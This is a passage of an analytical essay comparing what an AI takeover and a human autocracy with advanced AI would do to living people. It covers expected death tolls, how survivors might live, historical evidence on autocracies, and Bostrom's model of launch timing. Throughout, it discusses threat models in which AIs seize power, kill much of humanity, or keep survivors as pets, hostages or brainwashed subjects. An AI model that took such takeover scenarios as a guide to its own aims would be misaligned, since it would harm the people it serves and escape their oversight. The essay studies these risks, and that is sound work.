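MacAskill was more hopeful in a May 2026 comment in the discussion of *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026). He put the chance that the human species would last beyond 2100 after losing power at more than 50%, and perhaps at 80% or more. He calculated that all of current civilisation needs only about 1 part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and that keeping the species going would take a tiny fraction of that. He also argued that AIs would not need to kill everybody to gain power,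 and that hunting down every last person would waste effort. Some humans would therefore survive if a small fraction of the AIs had any reason to want them, such as nostalgia, a promise made to human allies or an interest in running experiments on people.

This is close to Greenblatt's 75% chance of avoiding extinction. But the species could survive as a few thousand people in a shelter while eight billion others died, so MacAskill's argument supports a low chance of extinction much better than it supports a low death toll. He still seems to expect fewer deaths than Greenblatt, since he thinks that in most scenarios where humans lose power, they will generally feel fine about it. MacAskill and Greenblatt may differ partly because MacAskill was considering any loss of power to AI, including a gradual and peaceful one, while Greenblatt was considering AIs that seize power.

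*Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025), a set of informal polls on a forum for effective altruists, asked separately how likely AGI was to cause a mass loss of life and how likely it was to disempower humanity without one. The median answer was 15% for both. Taken at face value, this makes the two outcomes about equally likely, but only 12 people answered the first question and at most seven answered the second. A February 2026 survey of 59 leading figures in AI safety can't show which outcome is more likely, because it asked for a single probability covering both extinction and permanent disempowerment.

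### Would anything like half of humanity die?

The average death rate could be one half even if a death toll near half of humanity is unlikely. In a comment on Hutchinson's essay, Linch mostly agreed with Greenblatt's notes but found a death rate of around 35% implausible after thinking through how a takeover would work. Linch thought that rates below 5% and above 95% were both more plausible, even if the takeover was very violent.

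A 2026 response to Greenblatt argued for this view at greater length. Its author expected people to fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil. Either they would stop the AI early, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals can keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. The author compared this with plane accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a few kill around half the passengers.

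This author gave a 29% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone or leave only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it would kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it would kill fewer than 1%. The author calculated from this that a takeover would kill 89% of people on average. But the calculation seems to assume that a takeover always kills at least 1% of people. If about half the people die in the middle group, deaths average 33% across all outcomes, and dividing that by the 37% chance that at least 1% die gives 89%. If 13 of the 63 percentage points were instead takeovers that killed almost no one, the average death toll given a takeover would be 33 divided by 50, or 66%. Much of the gap between this estimate and Greenblatt's could therefore come from how likely each author thinks such takeovers are.

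Greenblatt's estimates imply that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average, but they are consistent with no takeover killing close to half. Suppose every takeover that doesn't cause extinction kills either 3% or 97% of people. About a third of these takeovers would have to kill 97% to match his average of 35% for this group. A takeover would then have a 25% chance of killing everyone, about a 25% chance of killing nearly everyone, and about a 50% chance of killing hardly anyone.

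Any one person's risk of death is about 50% whether a takeover would kill half of humanity or is about equally likely to kill almost everyone or almost no one. But if it killed half, nearly every survivor would have lost close family or friends, whereas in the second case most survivors would still have the people they love.

Intermediate death tolls are also possible. A failed takeover might leave a pandemic behind, or AIs might start a nuclear war and then stop killing. Greenblatt also asked whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances of taking over much more than killing 30%. If not, an AI that started killing people might have little reason to continue until almost nobody was left.

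### How survivors might live

Writers on AI takeover have said much more about whether people would survive than about what survivors' lives would be like. There seems to be no published estimate of how likely they are to live well or badly.

People who survive an AI takeover could be materially rich. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats it as likely that humans will permanently lose power and all but a tiny part of the cosmic endowment, but still live as well as their relatively meagre resources allow. Those resources might be plenty for us. If MacAskill is right about how little civilisation needs now, a billionth of the solar system's resources would be about 10,000 times that amount. Greenblatt thought that, for AIs patient enough to wait, the loss from giving humans an entire star after a few decades would be negligible compared with the loss from the initial delay.

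*Quick polls on AGI doom* lists scenarios in which survivors' lives differ widely. In one, the AI keeps about a thousand people on a space station for ever. In another, it freezes people while its industry overheats the Earth, and revives them once the planet has recovered. In the mildest, it takes control without bloodshed and stops humans from settling space, but otherwise interferes very little, and their welfare rises rapidly. About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as "doom". One respondent expected AI to help a disempowered humanity end poverty and ageing quickly.

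A critic of the polls objected that such scenarios "aren't well described in the literature because they are not in a stable equilibrium". The critic argued that people who have no power, produce nothing useful and stand in the way of those in charge end up dead. This assumes that the AIs would not want to keep them alive, which Greenblatt and Christiano dispute. But people would be safe only as long as the AIs still wanted them alive, since the survivors could not protect themselves if that changed.

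Even an AI that always cared slightly about humans could treat them badly. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that grants any wish without safeguards, so that one person can destroy humanity by wishing for it. Another AI might limit people's wishes and keep them apart so that they couldn't kill each other, but all except the most careful would still ruin their minds or their lives. An AI might also govern forever by the moral values of the 2020s, or manipulate humanity's growth until people become what it prefers. Or it might put everyone into a simulation and leave them alone, and the first person to master the system would become its permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares use these scenarios to illustrate how many ways an AI could care slightly about humans, and do not predict any of them.

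The comparison with pets goes back at least to 1970, when Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, reportedly said that computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky. *Living with AGI*, one of the few pieces mainly about survivors' lives, describes a scenario in which an AI keeps people as tightly managed pets or "biological insurance", and discusses whether that life would be worth living.

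How survivors lived would probably depend on why the AIs had spared them. AIs that respected people's own wishes might leave them in their homes with most of their freedom. AIs that wanted subjects for experiments would not have that reason to treat people gently. If AIs kept humans only to sell to aliens, it might take the fewest resources to store everyone as brain scans and never run them, which Greenblatt would count as death. One of his readers thought a buyer willing to pay extra for awake people would probably care about their standard of living too. Greenblatt also thought someone might use humans as hostages and threaten to harm them, which he believed would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

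## How would living people fare under an autocrat with advanced AI?

Nobody seems to have estimated how many people would die under an autocrat with advanced AI, whereas Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of humanity. Under an autocrat, ordinary people could face anything from luxury to extermination. Past rulers had to keep most people alive and working because they needed them, and often repressed them because they feared them. A ruler with an automated economy and army might neither need nor fear them, in which case how they fared would depend mostly on what the ruler wanted.

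Rose Hadshar said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that life under such a regime could vary widely. In one scenario, the United States still holds elections, but nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins. Voters accept this because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and what to invest in. In worse scenarios, the ruling group oppresses everyone else, or people starve because machines have taken the work that paid for their food.

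### Why a ruler might keep people comfortable

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why people might live well under an autocrat. One is the wealth AI could produce, though the ruler would have to choose to share it. Hadshar points out in an interview that rich countries let people in poor countries starve, though they could easily afford to prevent it.

But rich countries also pay for a good deal of health care abroad. Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019), in *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality*, note that life expectancy rose by at least ten years between 1996 and 2016 in Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda, four undemocratic countries that received a lot of foreign aid. The donors mostly didn't depend on the people they helped. It seems that powerful people with a little goodwill can do a great deal for others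 while still leaving many to die.

Hadshar also argues, much as Davidson does, that a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to censor the press or torture dissidents. Research on past uprisings gives this some support. Perkoski and Chenoweth (2017) found that governments killed at least 1,000 civilians in just under half of major popular uprisings. Mass killing was less likely when the resistance was non-violent. They argue that non-violent campaigns put leaders in less physical danger, even when the campaigners want them to give up power. Another explanation may be that soldiers are less willing to shoot at unarmed crowds, a reluctance that a robot army would not have.

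Even if security makes rulers gentler, an autocrat would not be secure from the start. The most dangerous time would probably be the seizure of power and the years just after it, when rivals could still fight back. People alive today would live through that period. Hadshar adds that spite or a fanatical ideology could keep rulers cruel even after they had nothing left to fear.

Someone decent might also end up in charge. The struggle for power might favour unusually competent people, or someone might take over reluctantly because others were racing to build unsafe AI. Hadshar thinks this is perhaps not likely, and like Davidson, she expects people willing to seize power to have other bad traits. She doesn't find any of these reasons for hope particularly compelling, but thinks they deserve some weight.

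### What happens when rulers stop needing people

A ruler could do great harm without setting out to be cruel. Hadshar argues that even an initially well-intentioned ruler would have no incentive to keep promoting other people's interests once power was secure. The ruler would be tempted to ignore those interests whenever they became inconvenient, and would face no consequences for doing so. Democratic governments need broad public support, which usually stops a few extremists from using the state to commit atrocities, a check the Khmer Rouge did not face in Cambodia.

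David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks Cambodia may hold the record for the largest share of a population killed by its own government. But in another interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that even the worst governments have stopped well short of killing everyone, because they needed people. North Korea's rulers still have to feed their farmers and soldiers. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. If he is right, rulers' need for people has kept death tolls from going far above Cambodia's, and automation would remove that limit.

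*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), which Duvenaud co-wrote, sets out this dependence in more detail. States have relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. They needed educated workers and motivated soldiers to compete with one another, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Duvenaud's example is Prussia, which began educating its population in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed better-educated recruits. Its elites didn't want a more capable public, but competition with other states left them little choice.

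Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government. This limits how much a ruler can harm the part of the population that supplies the soldiers and police. AI could replace soldiers and police as well as workers and taxpayers, and it could predict protests early enough for the state to stop them. Hadshar notes that labour is the one valuable thing that almost everybody has and nobody can confiscate. Once machines can do all the work, most people will no longer be able to put pressure on a ruler by withholding their labour.

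The need for workers also protects everyday freedoms. Duvenaud believes that Canada's government ended its COVID-19 lockdowns earlier than public health officials wanted because the economy needed people to go out and work. When forest fires threatened the province of New Brunswick, the authorities banned people from walking in the woods but let industry continue there. A ruler who needed nobody's work could confine people for any small gain in safety or convenience.

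The closest existing precedent is the oil state. Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the social elite. Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia with Norway. In Saudi Arabia, the relatives of princes hold well-paid jobs with little real work, but anyone who makes trouble is likely to lose the job at the very least. Norway already had a strong democratic government and was able to commit to sharing the money.

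Citizens whose work the state doesn't need can evidently live well if they have political power when the country becomes rich. Under a human autocracy they would have lost that power, so even the comfortable would depend on the ruler's favour, much as Saudis do. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they show only part of what full automation might do.

People might also live comfortably at first and face hardship later. Duvenaud expects the early years of an automated economy to be good for most people, with cheap goods and excellent services. The danger comes when economic growth makes land or energy scarce again. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people stay rich but lose their influence, and a severe one, in which AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford basic necessities. Duvenaud imagines a government that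 comes to see a family living on an acre of land as criminally wasteful, because the same resources could run millions of virtual beings that it considers more deserving.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this would happen. He thought people would surely have secured an agreement to keep some of the Earth, since so much more was available in space. Duvenaud replied that such an agreement needs someone who can make promises on everyone's behalf. Monkeys in a forest beside a growing city may survive if a single government decides to protect the forest, but not if each neighbour is free to take a little more land.

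An autocrat with power over the whole world could make and enforce that promise. In this one respect, people might be safer under a well-disposed ruler than in a world of unrestrained competition. But the same ruler could clear the forest, and nobody could object.

### What existing autocracies show

Bollyky and colleagues tried to measure democracy's effect on adult health, using data from 170 countries. They took 15 countries that became democracies between 1980 and 2000 and stayed democratic until at least 2015. They compared each one with a weighted average of 55 lasting autocracies, chosen to match it in characteristics such as income, education, urbanisation and child mortality. Ten years after the change, life expectancy at age 15 was 3% higher in the new democracies than in their comparisons, or about 20 extra months for someone with 55 years left to live. The measure leaves out deaths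 from HIV, war and natural disasters, so it reflects ordinary health care much better than it reflects violence.

Free and fair elections seem to be the part of democracy that matters most for health. When the researchers removed them from their measure of democracy, the measure no longer had a statistically significant link with deaths from heart disease, road accidents or tuberculosis. The link remained when they removed freedom of expression or the right to vote instead. A leader who might lose the next election has a reason to pay for clinics and enforce drunk-driving laws. The study can't prove that democracy improves health, because democracy tends to go with other things that affect health, such as national income.

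Other research mostly points the same way. *Democracy Matters for Child Health* (2025) reports that most studies link democracy with better health, though a few find little or no effect and give more weight to factors such as income. *Interdependent Determinants of Health and Death?* (2023) cites a study in which countries becoming more autocratic had made less progress in extending health services, and their citizens paid more of the cost themselves. But *When do democratic transitions reduce or increase child mortality?* (2022) notes that child deaths were higher than expected for a time after Grenada and Suriname became democracies, and argues that the effect depends on how the transition happens.

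*Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) found fewer excess deaths in more democratic countries. Autocracies had seemed at first to have an advantage in the pandemic, since they could impose restrictions quickly and without debate. The paper attributes its disagreement with earlier work to that work's reliance on recorded COVID-19 deaths, whereas excess mortality also includes the deaths that countries failed to record as such.

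These differences in health are small compared with the number of people a murderous regime can kill. *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat, 2006) covers 163 episodes of mass killing in 71 countries between 1820 and 1998. It scores each country's democracy from 0 to 10 in each decade and divides the results into quarters. The most democratic quarter accounted for 0.1% of the deaths, while the less democratic half accounted for about 70 million.

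However, neither the frequency of mass killings nor the average number of victims fell steadily as democracy increased. The average number of victims was highest in the second-lowest quarter for democracy, not the lowest. After allowing for income, Easterly and colleagues found a clearly lower risk of mass killing only in countries with a perfect democracy score for a whole decade, where it was about two-thirds lower. Authoritarian governments may have kept some killings out of the historical record, which would make them look less deadly than they were.

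Five episodes of mass killing, in China, the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany, account for 71% of the deaths, though the analysis leaves out Cambodia and Rwanda for lack of complete data. The typical autocracy is therefore a poor guide to the average death toll, which depends on how often the very worst rulers come to power and how much they can do. Mass killing is also part of recent history. Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2020) list 201 episodes between 1946 and 2017 in which the killers deliberately targeted particular groups.

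Democracies also commit atrocities, as the University of Rhode Island's *New research challenges a common assumption* (2026) emphasises, using a database of 40 years of government-linked abuses. But Easterly and colleagues observe that most victims of massacres by democratic governments, such as people in the colonies and Native Americans, could not vote. Under a human autocracy, nobody outside the ruling group would have a vote that counted, so almost everyone would be as exposed as those victims.

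All this evidence is a poor guide to how a ruler who needs no one would behave, because every regime in these studies depended on human workers, officials and soldiers. Easterly and colleagues suggest that economic development gives a cold-hearted ruler more reason to keep people alive, because their labour becomes more productive, but also makes mass killing easier by providing technology and organisation. Advanced AI would make killing easier still while making most people's labour worthless to the ruler.

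On the other hand, many past victims died because a regime saw them as political opponents, and a ruler whom nobody could challenge would have less reason to kill such people. The historical averages combine the effects of needing people and fearing them, so we can't infer from them what a ruler who neither needed nor feared people would do.

They may also understate how long a bad regime could last. Hadshar notes that Nazi Germany fell because other powers conquered it, and the Soviet Union partly because it had more successful rivals. A single world government would have no rivals. She is sceptical of claims that any regime would last for ever, but a regime would have to last only a century for people alive today to spend the rest of their lives under it.

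### Would a ruler who needed nobody keep people alive?

Readers of Davidson's essay for Forethought disagreed about this. One argued that a ruler would still want other people around, because once our physical needs are met, most of what we want concerns other people, whether it is one person's unconditional love or a whole population's fear. A ruler can't have either if everyone is dead, and AI imitations probably wouldn't be satisfying.

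Another reader, the one who thought an unconstrained Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity, expected AI to do more than imitate people. Developers could make AIs that were funnier, braver, friendlier and more attractive than any human, and an uncaring dictator might prefer their company and replace people with them. The first reader accepted that some people's attachment to chatbots hints at this, but thought the desire for human company was too deeply built into us for most people to give up.

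Even if the first reader is right, the argument applies to fewer people than it seems to. One person can know perhaps a few thousand others, so a ruler who wanted friends, lovers and rivals could keep a court of that size and let everyone else die. A ruler who wanted to be worshipped by billions would have a reason to keep billions alive, but not necessarily to treat them well. As the second reader pointed out, dictators often use fear to make everyone submit.

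The second reader also argued that human wants have no limit. Two hundred years ago nobody would have called air conditioning a basic need, and a billionaire today may see staff to clean a mansion as one. A ruler might therefore never feel rich enough to leave resources for others. The reader suggested that the benefit people get from wealth grows roughly with its logarithm, so each doubling adds the same amount however rich they already are.

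But applied to someone who controls a large part of the universe, that formula suggests that sparing people would be easy. An autocrat who gave up a trillionth of their wealth, about what Greenblatt thought people would need, would lose less than two trillionths of the benefit they would get from doubling it, so even a faint dislike of mass murder would outweigh the loss.

The danger is greater while the ruler controls only the Earth, where people's homes and farms take up a substantial share of the useful land. It is also greater if the ruler hates certain groups, because killing them is then an aim in itself, which no amount of wealth removes.

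The expected number of deaths depends heavily on how often rulers would want to kill most of humanity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autocrat has a 5% chance of killing 95% of humanity, a 15% chance of killing a quarter (the share of Cambodia's population that the Khmer Rouge killed), and an 80% chance of killing almost nobody. On average, 8.5% of humanity would die. If the chance of killing 95% rose to 30% and the chance of killing almost nobody fell to 55%, the average would be about 32%. The chance of killing 95% would have to be about 49% for the average to reach one half, Greenblatt's figure for AI takeover.

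Even very selfish people rarely want humanity to die out, so it is hard to believe that nearly half of all possible autocrats would exterminate almost everyone. An autocrat would therefore probably kill fewer people on average than Greenblatt expects an AI takeover to kill. However, this judgement about human motives is untested, because every ruler so far has depended on other people.

### Fates worse than death

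Some people who survive an autocrat's rise to power might wish they had died. Davidson feared that a human ruler might act out of sadism or revenge, and a reader of the Forethought essay added many other motives for cruelty, including religious dogma, envy, curiosity, ideas of justice and the wish to keep people in their place. Another reader thought extinction caused by an AI could be preferable to rule by people willing to inflict severe suffering.

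The reader who expected rulers to want human company thought almost nothing was as bad as extinction, because survivors might still see a better regime. The exception was s-risks, or risks of suffering on an enormous scale, such as endless torture in a computer simulation.

Advanced technology could make torture worse even without simulations. Until now, the human lifespan has limited how long a victim could suffer. If AI led to medicine that let people live for centuries, a vindictive ruler could torture prisoners for that long. Large-scale cruelty has also needed many people willing to carry it out, and machines that always follow orders could replace them.

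A secure ruler would have no practical need for any of this, and most rulers would probably not want it. But hatred of a single ethnic group or political movement could be enough to condemn millions. One reader of Davidson's essay took some comfort from the fact that humans need sleep, eventually die and have only one body, which others can harm. Prisoners of past tyrants could at least hope to outlive them, but another reader replied that a ruler with powerful AI might escape all these limits, become immortal and have superhuman protection against assassins.

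## How can an outcome be scored by what it does to living people?

How bad a takeover would be for people now alive depends partly on how many of them it would kill, how bad it is to lose power without suffering in any other way, and what kind of life they would otherwise have had. Person-affecting views differ on whether people not yet born count, which matters a great deal if a cruel regime could outlast everyone alive today.

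### Whose lives count?

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and new generations*, argued that utilitarians have no duty to bring happy people into existence. In utilitarianism as he understood it, only an action's effects on people matter. A couple who decide not to have a child who would have been happy deprive nobody, because that child never exists. But if they have a child whose life is miserable, the child suffers. A child's expected misery is therefore a reason not to have it, but its expected happiness is not in itself a reason to have it.

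Narveson later described this position as being in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005) calls the idea behind this remark the intuition of neutrality, and thinks most of us have it. The intuition concerns only the new person's own life, so a child's effects on other people still count, such as delighting her family or competing with others for resources.

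Philosophers call this difference between happy and miserable lives the procreation asymmetry. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) defends the view that we have a strong moral reason not to create a life if we can foresee that it would not be worth living, but no reason to create a life just because it would be good.

### People who owe their existence to a takeover

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a difficulty for such views, now known as the non-identity problem. Narveson later described the cases that interested Parfit as ones in which a different decision or policy would have led to different children being born. A takeover would have this effect on a vast scale, because it would change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. Within a few generations, probably nobody alive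 would have existed without the takeover.

Suppose an autocracy lasts for a thousand years. People born in its fifth century have lives worth living, but only half as good as the lives other people would have had in a free society. These people can't complain that the takeover made them worse off, since without it they would never have been born. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, the takeover does no harm to anyone born after the first few generations. This conclusion is hard to accept, and it is the main reason to doubt a strict person-affecting view of very long regimes.

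On the strict view, what the ruler does later can still be wrong. A ruler who tortures a prisoner in the regime's fifth century makes that prisoner worse off than mercy would have. But this harm counts only against the torture, not the original seizure of power.

| Who counts | Comfortable autocracy | Cruel autocracy | AI takeover that spares people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | Little or no loss, unless losing power is itself a harm | A large loss, which stops growing when the last of them dies | Depends on how the AIs treat them |
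| Anyone who would be worse off than without the takeover | The same, apart from a few people who would have been born anyway | The same, with the same exception | The same, with the same exception |
| The same people, and anyone whose life is not worth living (the asymmetry) | The same, if later lives are worth living | A loss that grows with every miserable life | Could be very large if the AIs create beings that suffer |

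On all of these views, a comfortable autocracy and an AI takeover are equally bad if people fare equally well under both. The views disagree mainly about how to judge a cruel ruler. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can ignore the happy lives a ruler fails to create in other galaxies, but must count the miserable lives the ruler creates there. If a sadistic autocrat might fill many planets with suffering, the victims could far outnumber the eight billion people alive now. The size of the future then matters again, but only because a larger future could contain more suffering.

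Calculations of how an outcome affects living people usually avoid this problem by counting only those people, as Bostrom does in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The rest of this section does the same.

### A score for survival and welfare

A simple score uses two numbers. Let s be the share of living people who survive the takeover, and let q be the survivors' average lifetime welfare from then on, divided by the welfare of a reference life. The loss is 1 − s × q. If 90% of people survive and their lives are 80% as good as the reference life, the loss is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%.

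The result depends heavily on the reference life. Suppose an autocrat lets everyone live out an ordinary life of about 40 more years but withholds a treatment for ageing that would have let them live for 1,400. Compared with an ordinary life, q is 1 and nobody has lost anything, but compared with the life they could have had, q is about 0.03, a loss of 97%. The ordinary life is the right reference if the alternative to the takeover is a world without advanced AI, and the longer life is the right one if the alternative is a free society with advanced AI.

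The value of q can also be negative, if survivors' lives become worse than no life at all. The loss then exceeds 100% and would be smaller if the regime had killed more people. This sounds perverse, but it fits the fear that some survivors would wish they had died.

However, an average can hide a great deal of suffering. If 99% of people live as well as the reference life and 1% have lives ten times as bad as the reference life is good, q is still 0.89. If nobody dies, the loss is 11%, the same as if a regime had painlessly killed 11% of people and everyone else lived as well as the reference life. Similarly, killing half of humanity without changing the survivors' welfare scores the same as halving everyone's welfare without killing anyone. Anyone who thinks the worst off should get priority will also want to know how the losses are shared.

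The score also treats every death alike, so it is exact only if the dead would have had, on average, as much welfare ahead of them as the survivors. A takeover that killed mostly old people would destroy fewer years of life than s implies, at least when the reference is an ordinary lifespan.

### Losing power without suffering

If welfare consists only of experiences, disempowerment harms people only through the unpleasant feelings it causes. People might feel humiliated or afraid of what the ruler will do next. But if a few oligarchs secretly made all the important decisions while everyone else went on voting and growing richer, nobody would feel any loss, and q would be no lower.

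It could even be higher. One reader of Bostrom's paper imagined a luxurious utopia whose god-emperor gives everyone eternal life and brainwashes them to be grateful. The reader thought this far from ideal, but arguably much better than today's world, with all its death and suffering. That judgment is hard to dispute if only experiences matter. But when Greenblatt estimated deaths from AI takeover, he counted people as dead if an AI rewired their brains to make them approve of it. By that standard, s would be close to 0 and the loss close to 100%. The same regime could therefore score as a great gain or a near-total loss, depending on whether people still count as the same people after being brainwashed.

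Another possibility is that people's lives go worse when they don't get what they want, even if they never find out. Disempowerment then harms people who want a say in how the world is run, and the more they care, the greater the harm. Someone who has never voted and never wanted to might lose very little. But people often adapt their wishes to what they can get. A generation that resented the autocrat at first might be content after fifty years, so we would have to decide whether to judge their lives by their earlier wishes or their later ones.

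Neither approach captures the thought that something is wrong with being in another person's power even if you don't mind it. The philosopher Philip Pettit and others in the republican tradition define freedom as non-domination, which means nobody can interfere in your life whenever they please. A slave with a kind master may live well and do much as he likes, but he is not free, because his comfort depends on the master's goodwill. Everyone outside the ruling group would be in this position under a comfortable autocracy. People spared by AIs would be too, if an AI can count as a master.

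We could add this harm to the score by subtracting a penalty, d, from each survivor's welfare, which gives a loss of 1 − s × (q − d). If d is 0.2, an autocracy that keeps everyone alive and otherwise as well off as in the reference life has a loss of 20% instead of 0. A takeover that kills half of humanity and leaves the survivors equally well off has a loss of 60% instead of 50%. The penalty adds more to the autocracy's loss because more people survive to be dominated.

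The size of d is a matter of judgement, but anyone who would rather live comfortably under a ruler than die must think d is smaller than q. Most people would probably make that choice, so domination can make a comfortable autocracy considerably worse without making it as bad as extinction for the people living under it.

### Bostrom's calculation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* contains the most detailed calculation of what advanced AI might do for people now alive. Bostrom asks how large a risk of death living people should accept for the chance of a much longer life. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He doesn't compare AI takeover with human autocracy.

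The simplest version is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he takes the average person to have about 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

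If a launch has probability x of killing everyone at once, it gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years. That is more than the 40 they would have without it as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, each of those years counts double and the limit rises to 98.6%. These high limits depend on the enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, with no improvement in quality, the limit would be 33%.

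More generally, suppose that without superintelligence the yearly risk of death is m₀ and the quality of life is q₀, and that after a successful launch they are m₁ and q₁. Average remaining life is 1 divided by the yearly risk, so launching is better if (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀. Rearranging gives Bostrom's rule, x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

#### When waiting is worthwhile

Even when the risk is below 97%, waiting may be better than launching immediately, because researchers might make the AI safer with more time. In Bostrom's next model, safety work cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying at the usual rate of about 2.5% a year.

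Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% and a year's work would cut it by a tenth, to 27%. The chance of success would rise from 70% to 73%, a relative improvement of about 4%, which outweighs a 2.5% chance of dying during the year. If the risk were only 10%, the same rate of progress would raise the chance of success from 90% to 91%, a relative improvement of about 1%, and waiting would no longer be worth the risk of dying.

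Under the exact formula, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. If it halves every year, they should wait until it is about 3%. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at 69%, because most of them would die before further work made much difference. The wait is therefore longest when progress is slow but still fast enough to help people now alive.

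In the basic model, the launch isn't postponed forever, because the threshold applies to the current risk, which falls as people wait. One critic had worried that the launch would never happen because each year the people then alive would calculate that they should wait another few years.

The next table shows how Bostrom's further assumptions change the answer. Each row adds an assumption to the row above. The limits on risk in the first three rows follow from his formulas, and the rest comes from his tables. The waiting times assume that the risk falls by 10% a year.

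| Assumption | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never to launch | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count for 3% less with each year of delay | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
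| Additional years bring diminishing benefits | Between 50% and 80% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting has the largest effect on the limit because most of the gain lies centuries away. Someone who cares 3% less about each successive year gives very little weight to the year 3000, but almost full weight to the danger of dying soon. Bostrom models diminishing benefits with a formula that fits studies of how people value length of life. That formula would lower the limit from 97% to about 93% if there were no discounting and no improvement in quality of life.

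Bostrom also expects safety work to be unusually productive for a year or so once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then test the system itself. In several of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. People who are old, ill or poor have the least to lose and the most to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off makes the best launch date earlier.

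Medical progress without superintelligence would make it worthwhile to wait longer for safer AI. Bostrom calculates that if we became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would expose people to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. One critic objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he admits that it could change the answer considerably. Bostrom replied, without giving a probability, that technical progress on longevity had been slow so far but that AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up.

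#### Where autocracy would fit in

None of Bostrom's models includes human autocracy. In them, a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone a long and healthy life. He mentions coups and concentrated power only as possible side effects of trying to pause AI development, for example if a pause exempted military projects.

A comfortable autocracy would count as a complete success in these models if the ruler shared the medicine. If the ruler kept it from everyone else, the average person would gain almost nothing. One reader suggested that only billionaires might live for 1,400 years. There are about 3,000 billionaires, so this would raise the world's average remaining lifespan from 40 years to about 40.0005.

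A cruel autocracy wouldn't fit Bostrom's model, which requires the quality of life to be positive. Suppose that launching AI would certainly kill nobody, but might lead to a regime under which everyone lives for 1,400 years in a condition as bad as ordinary life is good. Any probability of this regime would cancel out an equal probability of success, so launching would be worse than doing nothing if the regime's probability were above about 49%.

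Another reader thought something like this was a typical way for alignment to go wrong. Powerful people might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in servitude forever. Someone else suggested that Bostrom excluded fates worse than death to avoid "arcane" matters, such as simulated worlds and trade between superintelligences. But another reader pointed out that fates worse than death already happen every day.

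The paper mentions AI takeovers that leave survivors only in a remark near the end. Bostrom says that living people might plausibly accept even a 100% chance of misaligned superintelligence, because it is far from certain to kill everyone, and cites Greenblatt's notes among other sources. If a takeover killed half of humanity, which is Greenblatt's guess at the average toll, the survivors would need only 80 more years of ordinary quality each to bring the average for everyone alive before the takeover to 40 years. If the AIs gave them 1,400 years each, the average would be 700. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the AIs would share their medicine with people they had just overthrown, and it gives no weight to the loss of all political power.

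### Killing 97% so that 3% can live longer

Bostrom explains in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One critic thought this undermined the whole argument. Launching superintelligence with a 97% chance of killing everyone would then be equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain killing horrifying, but it is better than the gamble for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, since the survivors could have children. The critic concluded that nobody who rejects the certain killing should accept the gamble.

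The critic found the same problem in the model with safety progress. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under that model is after about nine years, when there is still a 32% chance that everyone will die. Average remaining life would be 774 years, even though a few more decades of work could remove most of the danger.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy, and was not meant to show that a 97% risk was acceptable. It leaves out fairness and diminishing benefits. He also thought that killing people at random might differ morally from allowing technology to develop, even if the results were the same by every measure in the model. He added that choosing the survivors by lottery would give everyone an equal chance but leave them with very unequal lives, which matters to some egalitarians. The critic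 admitted overlooking this last point but didn't think it weakened the argument.

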